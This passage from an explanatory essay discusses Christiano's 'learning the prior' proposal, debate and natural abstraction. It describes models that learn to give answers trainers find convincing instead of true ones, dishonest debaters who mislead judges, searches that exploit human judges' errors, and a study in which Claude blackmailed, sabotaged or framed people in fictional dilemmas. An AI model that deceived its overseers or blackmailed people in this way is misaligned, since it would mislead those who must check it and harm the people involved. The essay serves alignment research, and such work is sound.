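The method also doesn't rule out rare failures. The final model is trained on a random sample of the cases it will later face, so its average performance is predictable. But Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in another comment that a model could give catastrophic answers so rarely that none would probably appear in training. Suppose a model fails at random in an average of one in 10,000 answers, and developers check 1,000 answers before using it for 10,000 more. The model has a 90% chance of passing the check and a 63% chance of failing at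 least once in use. Christiano agreed that the method only limits how badly the model does on average.

### Why the network's own prior might be unsafe

Besides the husky example, Christiano was concerned about questions whose answers nobody can check. *Notes on Learning the Prior* sets out the argument from a companion essay. A model could learn to answer such questions accurately, or to give whatever answer looks best to the people who train it. The second policy needs only a model of what people find convincing, so it may be simpler, and ordinary training may favour it.

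Mistakes in the training data make this problem worse. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes explained that a system that works out how its training labels are produced can reproduce the labellers' errors, while an honest model of the world is marked wrong on those examples. Training then rewards the first system for reproducing errors, which is what makes it untrustworthy. Under imitative generalisation, people would choose the assumptions that carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. The network would only have to imitate people on questions like those in its training.

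### When the explanation is too large to judge

A few pages of text cannot hold everything a large network learns. Christiano therefore allows z to be as large as a library, which people would consult with the help of other models. In debate, for example, two models argue about the answer to a question and cite short passages of z, and a person decides which model is right.

This may be enough for labelling a single picture, which needs only the passages about similar dogs. Judging the plausibility of the whole library is much harder, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows. If z makes 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. If the statements are either all true or all false, the chance is 99%. The probability therefore depends on how the statements are related, and people can think about only a few of them at once.

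Checking them in small groups does not solve the problem. When a four-sided die is rolled, the statements "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" are each true half the time. Any two are both true a quarter of the time, and all three are true together a quarter of the time. If the third statement is instead "it is 2 or 3", each statement and each pair has the same probability as before, but the three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could still cite the pairs as evidence that all three can be true at once.

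Geoffrey Irving, whose argument the *Notes* develop, added that the statements may not fall into separate topics. If a model generates z, many small rewordings may connect a sentence about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes. Each sentence would be closely related to the next, so the text would have no natural place to divide it into independent parts.

Christiano originally proposed organising z as a tree, in which each complex item unpacks into slightly simpler ones until a person can read them. People could also judge which of two versions of z is more plausible, without putting a number on either. In later comments, he moved away from the idea of z as a vast text and expected it to look more like the network itself.

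### An annotated network as the explanation

Barnes describes this alternative, in which z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The notes might record that one neuron detects dogs' ears and another gives the final answer "husky". The search adjusts the weights and the notes together, and people judge whether the combination makes sense. They would reject a combination in which the husky neuron took its input only from a snow detector, and not from detectors for ears, tail or fur.

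The network can then handle low-level vision, so nobody has to write out how to find an edge from pixel values. But the annotated network also gives people access to patterns they cannot see. A person who could not follow the instruction about the faint texture can easily read the output of a texture detector. The fit no longer excludes such patterns, so excluding them depends on whether people notice that the structure is implausible.

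The extreme case is an explanation that consists only of an instruction to copy the output of a large network. It would fit the training data very well but explain nothing. In the AXRP interview, Barnes said that the human prior has to give this explanation a low enough score that a more informative one is preferred, and that it was unclear how to do this. She knew of no version of the method that seemed likely to work. She thought the central difficulty was much the same as in interpretability research, where what a network has learned must be represented in a form that people can use and a computer can still optimise.

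### Wrong priors and persuasive explanations

Human priors can also be wrong. Doctors long found it implausible that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, so a prior taken from them would have counted against the true explanation. Under this objective, enough evidence can correct such an error as long as people don't give the true explanation a probability of zero, just as enough pictures overcame a thousandfold difference in plausibility in the husky example. But enough data can also overcome a prior that correctly counts against a false rule, if that rule holds throughout the training set. Letting evidence override the prior more easily makes both outcomes more likely.

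A defender can reply that no better standard is available. If well-informed people conclude that a network's prior is more reliable than their own on some subject, they can give more weight to its suggestions. This reply is reasonable where people can compare track records, but weaker for the questions that motivated the proposal, whose answers people can't check.

The search creates a further risk because it selects whatever scores highest with human judges, including anything that exploits their mistakes, just as adversarial attacks exploit a classifier's mistakes. The search also runs against models trained to predict people's judgments, and these may fail under attack as badly as DreamSim did.

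The second term of the objective provides part of the defence. A false label on an annotated network should lead people to wrong answers. For example, someone who believes that a boat detector finds pointed ears will misclassify dogs. But this constrains only claims that affect the training cases, so a persuasive falsehood about the new cases does not worsen the fit. Retraining the judgment models during the search helps with the models' errors, but not with people's own errors. To address those, Irving and Rohin Shah suggested studying which argument structures mislead people who see only a few statements at a time. Developers could then exclude such arguments or make sure that an opposing debater can always expose them with a simpler argument.

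### Training on stated reasons

Christiano and Barnes presented a research proposal without experiments. More recent work on language models tests the simpler idea that training on reasons carries over to new situations better than training on actions alone.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

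Training material that looked much less like the test had a larger effect. In this set, a user faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas themselves, and the model trained on the advice also behaved best on a separate, broader assessment.

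This is good evidence that the content of the training text affects how far good behaviour spreads, but it is less clear that the reasons are responsible. In the advice set, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Leaving it out raised the misbehaviour rate to 19%, but rewriting may improve an answer in many ways besides its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, so the results don't show whether the model's features became more like human concepts.

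Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more cautious. Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also reported to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model can therefore learn to state good reasons while its answers depend on computation it doesn't write out.

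### Whether capable learners need a human prior

Some researchers expect capable models to learn human-like concepts without anyone imposing them. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but temperature and pressure summarise nearly everything about them that matters across the room. Any learner that has to predict the world with limited capacity should keep such summaries and discard the other details. If "dog" and "tree" are summaries of the same kind, people and machines should both find them because they both learn from the same world.

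In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. As neural networks become more capable, they seem to represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. To measure this, researchers take captioned pictures, find each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and count how many they share.

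Critics object that common similarity scores can rise because networks get larger. When they correct for size, much of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappears, although the same items still tend to be close neighbours across models. The models also learn from photographs and sentences that people chose to publish, so some of the similarity may reflect human selection rather than the structure of the world.

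Similarity between networks is a poor guide to similarity with people. The robust networks that Qian and colleagues tested resembled one another far more than they resembled monkeys. The networks that agreed most with people about which item was the odd one out had mostly learned from pictures with text. This gives the hypothesis some support, but text also carries human judgments, which could explain the agreement.

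Adversarial examples are a more direct challenge. The transfer of attacks between models and the fixed-target experiment suggest that separate learners do converge, but partly on patterns that people don't see. But Li and colleagues found that these patterns help mainly with one learning task, so a learner with many tasks might drop them. And if attacks work because of superposition, a network could have the same concepts as people and still be easy to fool.

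How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A model that generates convincing faces must have captured most of what typical faces look like. But a search for the image that a face detector rates highest may still end in meaningless noise, because it finds the rare inputs that the detector gets wrong. Convergence on typical cases might be enough for a model that describes photographs, but not for one whose judgments another system is trying to maximise.

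Convergence would also make Christiano's proposal easier to carry out. If a network's concepts mostly correspond to human ones, a readable z could express most of what the network has learned, and people would have a better chance of judging it. If the network depends on many patterns that people have no concepts for, a readable z would have to leave them out and lose some accuracy.
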